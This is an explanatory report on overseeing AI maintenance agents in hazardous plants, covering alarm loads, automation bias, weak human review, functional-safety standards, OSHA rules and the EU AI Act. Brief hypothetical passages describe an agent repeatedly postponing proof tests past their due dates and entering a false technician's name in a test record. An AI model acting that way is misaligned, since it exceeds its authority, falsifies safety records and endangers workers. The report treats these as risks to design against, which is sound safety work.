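| During an upset | Up to 10 in the first 10 minutes is manageable, more than 100 is excessive | More than 10 in 10 minutes is a flood, which should be rare |

The figures are rules of thumb for control-room alarms, many of which an operator can deal with in a minute or two. An escalation about a machine takes longer. The agent in the example with 10,000 alerts a month sent technicians about 17 cases a day, roughly a ninth of the acceptable number of alarms under ISA-18.2. If each case took half an hour to inspect, the 17 would fill more than an eight-hour shift. A plant should therefore limit escalations by hours of work rather than number of cases.

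The share of false alarms matters as well as the number. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that most participants in a laboratory task responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If three-quarters were true, they responded to roughly three-quarters. Fewer than 4% of the agent's escalations concern a dangerous fault. A technician who matched that rate and couldn't tell which escalations were dangerous would inspect one in 27 and, on average, fewer than one of the 19 dangerous cases the agent reports each month.

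Real technicians would do better than that, because they read the message and know the machines. But the calculation shows how a plant could lose most of the benefit of a sensitive agent. On cost alone, inspecting every escalation is worthwhile if a missed fault costs more than 27 times as much as an inspection, and an ammonia leak easily does. Technicians who have found a healthy compressor 26 times may still doubt that the next inspection is worthwhile.

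### What trainee operators did with AI guidance

Ranking the alarms is one remedy, and telling operators what to do about them is another. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe an experiment with both. The 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering and a few university staff, ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The plant had 80 possible alarms. Each participant had an hour of training and then an hour to deal with three faults, with one of four kinds of support:

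| Group | Alarms | Procedures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not ranked | On paper |
| 2 | Ranked by urgency | On paper |
| 3 | Ranked by urgency | On screen |
| 4 | Ranked by urgency | On screen, with suggestions from an AI system |

Each fault was harder to handle than the last. In the first, the pressure controller on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to work a nitrogen valve by hand. In the second, the nitrogen valve failed, and the participant had to find this out and switch to a backup. In the third, a temperature controller and the manual control for cooling water both failed, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until somebody repaired them.

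Participants responded better when alarms were ranked. Those with unranked alarms took longer to react, opened more screens than they needed and acknowledged more alarms. Some chose the wrong procedure because they couldn't tell which alarm was critical, and found the right procedure only after the first had failed.

The AI suggestions had a more mixed reception. Several participants didn't notice them immediately, and some skipped crucial steps while following them. Many preferred the ordinary procedures on the screen. Others turned to the AI only when they realized they had no time to work through a procedure. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted, became confused and stopped using the AI.

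That last finding suggests a risk for maintenance agents, because technicians will usually have a manual as well as the agent's advice. On G-REDL, Bond followed the expert's email and never opened the relevant page of the manual. In the simulator, participants dropped the newer source and kept the familiar one. In both cases, people had two sets of instructions and used only one, which was not necessarily the right one. An agent's message should name the manual procedure it relies on and identify any step where its advice differs from that procedure.

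During the hardest fault, some participants failed to call the supervisor for help. The supervisor told those who did call to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none of them did, because other alarms kept distracting them. A maintenance planner could have the same difficulty when an urgent message about a seal arrives among 40 routine ones. Holding back the routine messages until someone has accepted the urgent one would probably work better than asking the planner to ignore them.

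Small features of the screen also caused errors. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because the two buttons were the same colour. The researchers changed the shutdown button to blue, which turned out to be the colour of the close button, and another participant made the same mistake. Participants who used the AI also frequently forgot to press the button that acknowledged a suggestion. If a plant passes unacknowledged escalations to the next person, forgetting would call out a second technician to a case the first is already handling.

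The study is limited as evidence about technicians because its participants were students with an hour's training. They lack an experienced operator's knowledge of which alarms usually matter, and may be more willing to try new software. The 2024 paper also focuses on describing behaviour rather than comparing the groups statistically, so it is better evidence of how people misuse guidance than of how much the guidance improves their response.

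### Agreeing with the machine

Participants in the simulator often trusted the AI too little. The opposite error is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated aid indicates instead of looking for other evidence. It can lead people to miss a problem because the aid gave no warning, or to act on a wrong recommendation even when other instruments contradict it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found that a usually reliable automated aid made students worse at responding to events it failed to announce. In a simulated flight task, students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of these events, compared with 59% for students who had it.

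Professional experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced got 46% right.

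Published experiments of this kind seem to involve pilots, doctors and students far more often than maintenance staff, so the size of the effect in a plant is uncertain. The one closest to a vibration analyst's work may be *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), in which Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants generally checked less information than they needed to verify a diagnosis, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least.

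Unlike radiologists, technicians often find out soon whether a diagnosis was right. If the software reports a worn bearing, somebody opens the machine and sees the bearing. But if it reports that the bearing is healthy, nobody opens the machine, so technicians learn about needless repairs much faster than about missed faults. They could come to think the software is overcautious, even though the faults it misses are more dangerous than the needless repairs.

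Relying on an aid may also weaken the skill needed to check it. The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After the centres introduced it, the rate fell to 22.4% in colonoscopies done without AI. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

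Nothing comparable seems to exist for vibration analysts, but the conditions are similar. When an agent handles the routine spectra, analysts see fewer and stranger ones and get less practice recognizing what is normal. A plant could have its analysts diagnose a sample of machines each month before they see the software's answer. When a crew later opens one of those machines, the plant can check both diagnoses against what the crew finds. This would take a few hours a month and would give the plant its first warning if either the analysts or the software got worse.

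### When an approval adds little

If people miss warnings, defer to software and lose practice, human review may give less protection than a plant expects. Suppose an agent asks to postpone 200 maintenance jobs a month, and four of the requests are unsafe. A reviewer who examines every request and recognizes 80% of the unsafe ones would stop about three a month. If the reviewer has time to examine only 40 requests, picks them at random and approves the rest unread, the average falls to 0.64 a month, or about two every three months. Every approved request would carry the same signature, whether or not the reviewer had read it.

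A review like that can be worse than no review if the plant relies on it. Managers may give an agent wider permissions because a person approves its work, and the person may approve quickly because the agent is usually right. Something similar happened with G-REDL, where Bond relied on Eurocopter's advice and Eurocopter relied on an inspection that Bond had not done. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of faults would together miss 1%, but if the second check starts from the first one's conclusion, they can together still miss close to 10%.

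The argument is strongest against blanket approval. It doesn't show that review is useless when the reviewer has time, fresh evidence and the power to refuse. In the example, if all four unsafe requests were among 40 that concern hazardous equipment, a reviewer who spent the same total time on only those 40 would stop about three of the four. Sending fewer cases to people is therefore partly a safety measure, provided that ordinary software, not the agent, decides which cases concern hazardous equipment.

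Researchers have tested several ways to make reviewers think for themselves. In one study, Bahner and colleagues let some participants experience failures of the diagnostic aid during training. These participants later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but the training didn't eliminate the risk of following a wrong one. A plant could train its technicians in the same way, using recorded cases in which its own software was wrong.

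Holding people accountable can help, depending on what they are accountable for. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students made fewer errors with an automated aid when they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. A supervisor whose manager asks only about overdue approvals has an incentive to approve quickly rather than check carefully.

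The order in which a reviewer sees the evidence also matters. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that slowed people down, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. People followed wrong advice less often with the slower designs, but liked them less. The study's 199 participants were choosing ingredients for healthier meals rather than approving work on a compressor. Still, the idea is easy to try. The software could show a technician the vibration spectrum and the gas reading, ask for a judgement, and only then show its own diagnosis.

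A reviewer who had to do this 200 times a month would soon type anything to reach the next screen, so it suits only a few reserved decisions, such as whether to keep running the compressor with a damaged bearing.

A plant can also use its records to look for reviews in which the reviewer did not properly consider the evidence. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) used the formaldehyde experiment to test whether data that a control system can already log about the process and the operator's actions predict a correct response to an alarm. Some of these measures did, without data from eye-tracking glasses or sensors on the operator's head. For maintenance approvals, the equivalent measures could be whether the reviewer opened the evidence, how long they spent on it and how often they refused approval.

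A reviewer can satisfy these measures without thinking, for example by leaving a chart open for five minutes. Seeded cases are harder to fake. Once a month, an engineer could add an unsafe postponement request to the queue, with the software set to stop it from taking effect, and see whether the reviewer refuses it. If the reviewer approves it, the workload or the screen may be as much the cause as the reviewer, so the plant should check how many other requests were waiting that day before it blames anyone.

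## What do engineering safety standards require?

Technicians can overlook a warning or approve a request they haven't read, so a plant needs a reason to rely on them. Functional-safety standards, which cover the automatic protection of plants and machines, set conditions for relying on a person or machine to prevent an accident. Their committees wrote them mostly for shutdown valves and alarms, so a plant with maintenance AI has to work out for itself which rules apply.

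### The standards for safety functions

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for safety functions and defines the safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. ISO 13849 covers machinery controls, such as an interlock that stops a machine when somebody opens its guard, and grades them from a to e instead of by SIL. Of the three, IEC 61511 best fits the ammonia shut-off valve in the illustration.

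| Document | What it governs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Safety functions in any industry | 2010 edition; a third edition is close to approval |
| IEC 61511 | Safety functions in process plants | Part 1 dates from 2016, with a 2017 amendment |
| ISO 13849-1 | Safety functions in machine controls | 2023 edition |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in and around safety functions | 2024 report, guidance only |
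| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | The same subject, with requirements | In draft |

IEC (2026) lists 13 November 2026 as the closing date for voting on the third edition of IEC 61508, part 1. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). For IEC 61511, IEC (2026) still lists the 2016 text of part 1 with its amendment. *ARC-2* (2026), a paper on continuous compliance, cites the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1. TR 5469 is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

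### Why protection layers have to be independent

Process plants usually protect people with several safeguards, each of which can prevent an accident if the others fail. IEC 61511 counts a safeguard as a protection layer only if it is independent of the others, because engineers multiply the layers' chances of failure to estimate the chance that they all fail.

Suppose a gas alarm prompts an operator to stop the ammonia compressor, and this alarm-and-operator response fails one time in ten. The automatic shut-off function has an average probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.0088. If the two fail independently, both will fail in about 0.0009 of leaks (0.1 × 0.0088), or roughly one in 1,100.

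Now suppose they share a gas detector, and a dead detector accounts for 0.003 of the shut-off function's 0.0088. Whenever the detector is dead, the operator hears no alarm either. The chance that both fail is then about

0.003 + 0.1 × 0.0058 ≈ 0.0036

or once in 280 leaks, four times as often as the simple multiplication suggests. A shared power supply, a shared network or one technician's repeated calibration error can do the same. Engineers call these common cause failures, and IEC lists new requirements on them among the changes to part 2 of IEC 61508, which covers hardware.

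A protection layer also has to be independent of whatever starts the accident. Suppose a maintenance agent postpones work on the compressor bearing until day 45, and the bearing fails on day 30. The plant can't count a warning from the same agent as protection against that failure, because one misjudgement can cause both the delay and the missing warning. A second agent would add little protection if it read the same sensor and ran on the same language model.

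The 2025 draft of the new edition of IEC 61508, CENELEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), also uses "independence" in another sense, in an annex on how independent the people who verify, validate and audit the work must be. This stops engineers from being the only ones to check their own designs. It doesn't separate the layers themselves, so two well-audited layers can still share a detector.

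### Is a maintenance model within their scope?

According to TR 5469, mature functional-safety standards did not cover AI in 2024, and some prohibited it. A plant therefore has to start from the general definitions. In IEC 61508, a safety-related system carries out the safety functions needed to reach or keep a safe state, and provides the necessary reliability alone or together with other measures. For a maintenance model, this suggests four questions:

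1. Does the model's output trigger, block or adjust a safety function? If so, the model is part of the safety-related system and has to meet the standard's requirements.
2. Does the plant's PFD calculation count on the model to find faults? If so, the safety function relies on the model, even if the model never stops a machine.
3. Can the model change something the safety function depends on, such as a proof-test date? If so, the model may stay outside the safety-related system, but the plant has to control each change as the standard requires.
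4. Does the hazard analysis count on a person to act on the model's warning? If so, the warning and the response together form a protection layer and have to qualify as one.

If every answer is no, the model is only advisory. This is true of the software that estimates the bearing's remaining life and sends the figure to a vibration analyst, provided nobody has used its warnings to justify weaker protection elsewhere. Functional-safety standards would then place no requirements on the model, but they would still apply to the gas detectors and the shut-off valve.

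A model that changes test intervals is harder to classify. It performs no safety function, but skipping one proof test lowers the shut-off function from SIL 2 to SIL 1. CENELEC's draft has separate requirements for operation and maintenance and for modifications, and these apply to a longer interval whoever suggests it. The model may propose the new date, but the plant has to justify it as it would an engineer's proposal.

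Reliance can also arise by accident. Suppose a model watches the shut-off valve's signals, and its vendor states that it detects 60% of dangerous faults. An engineer subtracts those faults from the calculation, which reduces the undetected ones from 2 to 0.8 per million hours. With a proof test every two years instead of every year, the average PFD is

0.0000008 × 17,520 / 2 ≈ 0.0070

which is still SIL 2. The plant has halved its testing, apparently without losing any protection. But if the model actually detects none of the faults, the average PFD is 0.0175, which is SIL 1. Nobody connected the model to the valve, and the valve's rating now depends on it. IEC's list of changes to part 2 also includes requirements on diagnostic functions, the kind of fault detection on which this calculation relies.

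### Can an alarm and a person count as protection?

They can, within limits. IEC 61511 allows a plant to claim that its ordinary control system, including the alarms, reduces a risk by a factor of at most 10. A larger claim requires a system built to the standard's rules for safety functions. In layer of protection analysis, a common method for adding up such claims, engineers usually give an alarm and the operator's response a factor of 10 as well, if they meet these conditions:

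- The alarm and the response share no equipment with the failure that starts the accident or with another layer that the plant counts.
- Somebody is always in a position to receive the alarm.
- The alarm calls for one definite action, which a written procedure describes and staff have practised.
- There is time to notice the alarm, decide, act and let the plant respond before anyone is hurt.
- The plant regularly tests the alarm, the response and the equipment involved.

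The risk reduction factor applies to the whole chain. Suppose the software misses 3% of dangerous faults, technicians respond wrongly or too late to 8% of the alarms they receive, and the equipment that stops the compressor fails 1% of the time. Each part works more than 90% of the time, but the whole chain works in only 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.99, or 88%, of cases. It fails in about 12%, and a factor of 10 allows at most 10%.

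By the rule of three, a plant needs about 30 independent drills without a failure before it can be 95% confident that the chain fails no more than one time in ten. At one drill a month, collecting this evidence for the claim takes two and a half years.

The hand-over message about the compressor bearing would not qualify. The shift supervisor has to decide whether the machine can keep running and is given three options, so the outcome depends on the supervisor's judgement. The decision goes to a person because it needs judgement, but this also prevents the plant from assigning it a reliable success rate. An alarm that means "gas at the seal, leave the room and press the stop button" could qualify. A plant should therefore design its protection as if nobody would answer the escalation, and treat a good decision by the supervisor as additional safety.

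The standards give limited guidance on the role of people. CENELEC's draft recognizes that a person can be part of a safety-related system but doesn't consider the related human-factor requirements in detail. TR 5469 is more sceptical than many vendors' descriptions of "a human in the loop", warning that human oversight sometimes fails to reduce a risk enough and can add new ones. In its example, a driver who hasn't noticed black ice takes over from an autonomous car because the car seems to be driving too cautiously. A supervisor could make the same mistake by restoring a compressor's load without knowing why the software had reduced it.

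One remedy in TR 5469 is a separate system that helps the supervisor by simulating the outcomes of different decisions. The simulation would need to model the seal as well as the bearing, or it could make the wrong decision look safe.

### How TR 5469 classifies AI

TR 5469 classifies AI by usage level, which is how close it is to a safety function, and by technology class, which is how well engineers can verify it. TR 5469 doesn't discuss maintenance scheduling, so this report adds the maintenance examples in this table.

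| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible maintenance example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A model closes the ammonia valve when it predicts a leak |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions automatically | A model inside the shut-off system diagnoses faults in the valve |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, with or without automated decisions in what it helps to develop | A model helps engineers write the valve's control program |
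| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model sets the valve's proof-test dates |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it | A model forecasts bearing wear on an office fan |

A model that advises on that bearing fits level C better than level D, even if a person makes the decision and the model can't change anything itself. The report's example of level C is a technique that changes the demand rate, meaning how often a safety system has to act. Good advice lowers that rate, and bad advice raises it. If the model wrongly advises keeping the ammonia compressor running and the seal breaks, the shut-off valve has to act when it otherwise wouldn't have.

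Published work also blurs the boundary. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes software for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. The software estimates the size of a leak from early sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread, with confidence bounds. Operators can then act before the concentration reaches the lower flammability limit, about 4% hydrogen in air, at which a separate system shuts down refuelling. The researchers tested the forecasts on recorded releases in an open-ended channel because they knew of no publicly available data from inside a ship.

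Flehmig and colleagues place the software at level D. The shutdown uses conventional logic and works regardless of what the software predicts, which is a good design for any advisory system. However, the forecasts are meant to help operators avoid emergency shutdowns, so they would change how often the shutdown is needed (the demand rate), as in the report's example of level C. The forecasts and the shutdown also use the same sensor readings, which is acceptable as long as the shutdown alone provides the required protection. If a port later counted the forecast and the operator as an extra layer of protection, one faulty sensor could make both layers fail.

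The usage level matters most for AI that is difficult to verify. TR 5469 defines three technology classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the AI under existing functional-safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards cover it only partly, but additional methods can fill the gap.
- Class III: no known methods are sufficient.

Existing risk-reduction methods are enough for all three classes at level D, but only for class I at levels A to C. At those levels, class II needs additional requirements, and the report identifies no adequate set for class III.

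Most neural networks probably belong to class II or III, and a general language model looks like class III. If so, TR 5469 offers no accepted way to justify a language-model agent that sets proof-test dates on its own. The agent could still draft work orders for office fans. A plant could instead set the test dates with a short program that applies SINTEF's published rule for test intervals. Engineers can check that program line by line, so it would probably count as class I. The agent could collect the records and explain the result.

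Under the report, a model at levels A to C must also finish learning before the plant uses it, while a model at level D may keep learning. An agent that adjusts its advice on the ammonia compressor after every technician's reply would not meet this requirement if level C is the right classification. The requirement seems sensible, because otherwise the model in use would differ from the one engineers tested. TR 5469 adds that repeated learning from common cases can lead a model to overlook rare but critical ones, which matters here because seal failures are rare.

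### What the next edition will change

TR 5469 contains no binding requirements. TS 22440, a multi-part technical specification, is meant to supply them. AI specialists and functional-safety specialists from ISO and IEC are writing it together, according to BSI, the British standards body. Voting on the committee draft of part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

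The third edition of IEC 61508 will depend on TS 22440. CENELEC's draft covers class I software directly, but class II software only in combination with that specification. The draft doesn't cover class III software, though a plant could apply a SIL to the hardware that runs it. A vendor could then truthfully advertise a SIL-rated computer running a language model, so buyers should ask what the rating covers.

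TS 22440 may not settle the question of maintenance scheduling either. In *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN says part 1 covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against a system that uses AI, and AI used to design, develop and verify safety functions. An agent that postpones the proof test of a conventional valve doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

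### Who judges a vibration reading?

Condition-monitoring standards are closer to a technician's daily work. They give plenty of advice on getting a reliable result, but mostly leave the plant to decide what to do when a result indicates danger.

ISO 17359 (third edition, 2018) gives general guidelines for a monitoring programme. The plant lists its machines, works out which failures matter, chooses measurements and alarm limits, diagnoses any fault and selects the maintenance work. If confidence in the diagnosis is low, the plant makes further checks before selecting the work. ISO 13381-1 (2025), which covers failure prediction, adds a stated confidence level for the forecast. Neither standard seems to specify how confident a plant must be before it postpones a repair, or who must accept the remaining risk.

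ISO 20816, which has been replacing the older ISO 10816 part by part, gives limits for overall vibration. It divides the readings into four zones:

| Zone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Typical of a newly commissioned machine |
| B | Acceptable for unrestricted long-term running |
| C | Unsatisfactory for continuous long-term running, though the machine may run for a limited period until there is an opportunity for repair |
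| D | Severe enough to damage the machine |

Zone C describes the compressor's situation well, but "a limited period" is too vague for the supervisor to judge whether 45 days is too long. The zones also depend on the machine and its vibration, not its contents, so two identical compressors with the same reading fall into the same zone even if one contains ammonia and the other a harmless gas. An early bearing fault may not change the zone, because a small peak at the bearing's frequency adds little to the overall vibration. An agent that used the zones to decide when to escalate could therefore miss the fault until late.

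ISO 18436 covers the people who interpret the measurements. Its part on vibration analysts defines four categories, from staff who take routine readings to specialists who handle complex diagnoses. A certificate shows that someone has the training, experience and exam results for one of these categories. It doesn't authorize them to keep a dangerous machine running, so the plant still has to choose who makes that decision.

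The series has no category for software. If an agent replaces a certified analyst, the plant loses a documented qualification and has to find other evidence that the diagnoses are sound. A benchmark score is a poor substitute, particularly if the benchmark doesn't cover compressors. The plant could have a certified analyst review every diagnosis that leads to a reserved decision and let the agent handle routine readings alone.

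Under API 670, the standard for machinery protection, nobody judges a reading during an emergency, because engineers have set the trip limits beforehand.

NFPA 70B, the US National Fire Protection Association's document on electrical maintenance, changed from a recommended practice to a standard with its 2023 edition. *AI and Predictive Maintenance*, a trade article in EC&M, describes the new standard as a move towards maintenance based on the equipment's condition. The article treats an engineer's judgement as the final, compulsory step after any AI analysis, but that is the author's position and not a quotation from NFPA 70B.

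The article's cases show that somebody has to look at the data. At several hospitals and industrial sites, relays and meters had recorded voltage disturbances and other warning signs that nobody had reviewed. At another site, staff compared successive infrared inspections and noticed that one cable connection was slowly getting warmer, a trend that a single annual inspection would not have shown. They remade the connection before it failed.

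### No standard sets an acceptable miss rate

None of these standards appears to specify what share of dangerous faults a maintenance system may fail to escalate. ISA-18.2 has figures for how many alarms an operator can handle, but they don't cover alarms that should have been raised and weren't. There also seems to be no standard for what a hand-over from an AI system should contain, or for how long a reviewer should spend on one.

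Part of the gap comes from how the standards classify ways to reduce risk. IEC 61508 recognizes three, in order of priority: safer design, protective devices, and information for users. TR 5469 provides methods only for AI in protective devices. A warning that leaves the decision to a technician is closer to information for users, for which TR 5469 offers no method.

A single figure for every plant would make little sense anyway, because the acceptable miss rate depends on the other protection. Suppose bearing wear would break the compressor's seal once in 20 years if nobody intervened. The shut-off function fails in 0.0088 of cases, and someone is in the room 10% of the time. The expected rate of injuries is

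0.05 × 0.0088 × 0.1 ≈ 0.000044

a year. If the plant's limit is 0.00001, warnings and the response to them have to prevent at least 77% of the seal failures. To keep the calculation simple, assume that every warning carries a fixed instruction to stop the compressor, that technicians carry it out correctly 90% of the time, and that the stop works 99% of the time. The system may then miss up to about 13% of the dangerous faults.

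Skipping one proof test of the shut-off valve doubles the function's average probability of failure on demand to 0.0175. The plant then has to prevent 89% of the seal failures, and the acceptable miss rate falls from 13% to about 0.6%. By the rule of three, 100 independent test cases without a miss would be enough to support the 13% limit, but the 0.6% limit would require about 500.

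## What do laws and regulators require?

The law doesn't set an acceptable miss rate either. In the United States, workplace-safety rules govern how employers inspect, repair and isolate dangerous equipment, whatever software they use to plan the work. The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates companies that supply AI, and its detailed requirements apply only to high-risk systems. The software that monitors the ammonia compressor in the illustration may well fall outside that category, even though its mistakes could injure people.

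### The US process-safety rule

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces a rule on catastrophic chemical releases, 29 CFR 1910.119. It covers any process that holds a listed chemical above a threshold, which for anhydrous ammonia is 10,000 pounds. eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, part of the US government's online legal code, gives the text as of August 2026. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it governs most of what a maintenance agent might change.

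| The agent wants to | The employer has to |
|---|---|
| Change how often the shut-off valve is tested | Follow manufacturers' recommendations and good engineering practice, and test more often if operating experience shows the need |
| Close a test as complete | Record the date, the equipment, the test, the result and the name of the person who did it |
| Leave a faulty gas detector in service | Correct the fault before further use, or in a safe and timely manner with measures that keep operation safe |
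| Change a maintenance procedure | Consider the technical basis, the effect on safety, the duration and the authorization required before making the change |
| Stop the compressor in an emergency | Have written procedures that state when to stop and make qualified operators responsible for stopping |

The first three rows come from the mechanical integrity requirements, which apply to pressure vessels, storage tanks, piping, relief devices, emergency shutdown systems, controls and pumps. The list covers the shut-off valve and the gas detectors but doesn't include compressors. On a plain reading, it also covers a vibration sensor, because "controls" include monitoring devices and sensors. OSHA asked for comments in December 2013 on extending these requirements to any safety-critical equipment, according to *OSHA RFI*, a note by the consultancy Primatech. The list in the 2026 text still ends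 with pumps and has no such general category.

The rest of the rule still applies to the compressor. The employer's hazard analysis, operating procedures and management of change cover the whole process, and the employer has to document that its equipment complies with good engineering practice. The absence of compressors from the mechanical-integrity list therefore doesn't leave an agent free to set any date.

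Under the provision on test intervals, operating experience can require the employer to test more often, but the rule doesn't mention experience as a reason to test less often. Ten clean tests of the shut-off valve therefore wouldn't justify a longer interval unless a recognized engineering method supported it. This is similar to the principle that software may bring a job forward more freely than it may postpone one.

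The record of a test must name the person who did it. A model that infers from a valve's signals that the valve would close hasn't produced such a record, however accurate the inference is. An agent could fill in the form from a technician's notes, but if it entered the name of a technician who hadn't done the test, the plant would have an untested valve and a false safety record.

The rule's provision on deficiencies comes closest to addressing whether to keep operating with a known fault. It allows continued operation only if the employer takes the measures needed to make it safe. If a gas detector has failed, that might mean posting a technician in the room with a portable meter. A forecast that a leak is unlikely probably wouldn't be enough on its own, because it estimates the risk without reducing it.

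### When a new date is a "change"

Management of change is the procedure an employer follows before it alters a process. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning a part that meets the same design specification, so an employer can fit an identical bearing on the compressor without following the procedure. It must follow the procedure before fitting a bearing of a different design. The same applies before it changes the shut-off valve test from every year to every two years, if the yearly test is part of the plant's written maintenance procedures.

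A scheduler also makes thousands of small changes that fall between these cases. Moving a lubrication job from Tuesday to Thursday within its permitted window changes no procedure, but moving a proof test past its due date violates one. If the agent repeatedly delays proof tests this way, the plant has in effect adopted a longer test interval without assessing it.

The employer has to consider the safety effects before the change, so it would not be enough for an engineer to review on Friday the test intervals the agent had set during the week. The plant could, however, assess a range of changes once and let the agent work within it. For example, engineers might approve in advance that the agent may bring an oil sample forward by up to a month. Installing the agent is probably a change too, since it alters the technology or procedures the plant uses to maintain a covered process. Operators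 and maintenance staff whose jobs it affects would then need training before the agent starts work.

The rule requires the plant's procedure to address authorization but doesn't specify who must authorize a change. An employer could write a procedure that lets the agent approve its own proposals. The employer would struggle to defend that procedure after an accident, because someone still has to show that the plant considered the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety.

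### Why the employer stays responsible

The rule requires the employer to correct deficiencies, document tests and certify each year that the operating procedures are current. No provision transfers any of these duties to the person or software that scheduled the test. If a vendor's AI agent postpones a valve test and the valve then fails, OSHA will ask the plant why nobody tested the valve, though the plant may be able to recover money from the vendor under their contract.

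The rule requires contractors who do maintenance on or near a covered process to train their workers and report any hazards they find. A software company that never sends anyone to the site doesn't obviously fit that description, so a plant can't assume that its AI vendor has the same duties as its repair contractor.

The employer also has to investigate any incident that caused a catastrophic release or could reasonably have caused one, starting within 48 hours. A missed escalation that a technician caught by chance could qualify. To investigate it, the plant needs the sensor data, the agent's instructions and the model version from the time of the incident, but a vendor may have already overwritten them. The purchase contract should require these records to be kept.

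The team that carries out the hazard analysis must include at least one employee with experience of that particular process, a role software can't fill. A qualified team must also update the analysis at least every five years. A plant that installs an agent soon after an update shouldn't wait for the next one to consider what happens if the agent misses a fault.

### Only an authorized person can lock out a machine

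A technician who opens a compressor can be hurt if somebody restarts it or if gas remains under pressure inside. OSHA's lockout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, covers both kinds of hazardous energy. It defines an authorized employee as a person who locks out or tags out a machine to service it (copy published by Iowa State University, 2019). The employer has to train that person to recognize and control that energy.

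Before work starts, the authorized employee isolates the machine, attaches a personal lock or tag, releases any stored energy and checks that the machine is de-energized. After the work, someone must check that tools are out of the machine and people are clear of it. The person who attached the lock or tag then removes it. If that person has gone home, the employer may have someone else remove it, but only under a documented procedure that includes checking that the absent employee has left the site and trying to reach them.

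These steps limit what software can do, because the rule doesn't accept push buttons, selector switches or other control-circuit devices as a means of isolation. An isolating device has to physically block the energy, as a disconnect switch or a closed valve does. An agent may stop the compressor and see "stopped" on the control system, but that doesn't make it safe for a technician to open the casing, because a contact could be stuck or another program could send a start command.

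An agent can choose the date of a repair without breaking the lockout rule, so it could book the bearing job for 3 a.m. on Sunday. But the job can't begin until an authorized employee has isolated the compressor, and the agent shouldn't be able to mark that step as complete. If the only person trained for the task is off that night, nobody may legally do the work then.

### What the EU counts as a safety component

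The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places its heaviest requirements on high-risk systems. A maintenance system can be high-risk if it is a safety component, either of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a pressure vessel, or in critical infrastructure, such as the gas or water supply.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. It also qualifies, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger them.

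Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, includes a new paragraph that excludes from the definition systems used solely for non-safety aspects of optimization, efficiency, automation or convenience. The next paragraph reverses that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Vendors often advertise maintenance software as a way to reduce downtime and costs, but they can't escape the definition just by calling a safety-critical scheduler an efficiency tool.

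The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply the idea directly to maintenance. This consultation draft dates from May 2026, before the Omnibus became law, but it already tied a safety function to its intended purpose. Its list of preventive safety functions includes detecting worn parts that may need replacement, if their failure could hurt people. That fairly describes the software that monitors the compressor's bearing.

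The draft also counts false negatives, late outputs and gradual loss of accuracy as failures, so a missed or delayed escalation would count too. The danger has to be more than theoretical, and purely financial loss doesn't count. In one of the draft's examples, AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire. By the same reasoning, a maintenance scheduler meant to save money would qualify if a wrong date could leave a failing seal holding back ammonia.

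### Most of the work is in the other condition

An AI system that is a safety component of a product is high-risk only if the law also requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks the product before it goes on sale. According to the European Commission, a product can meet this condition even if its manufacturer is allowed to skip the independent check by following official harmonized standards. The law still subjects such products to stricter scrutiny.

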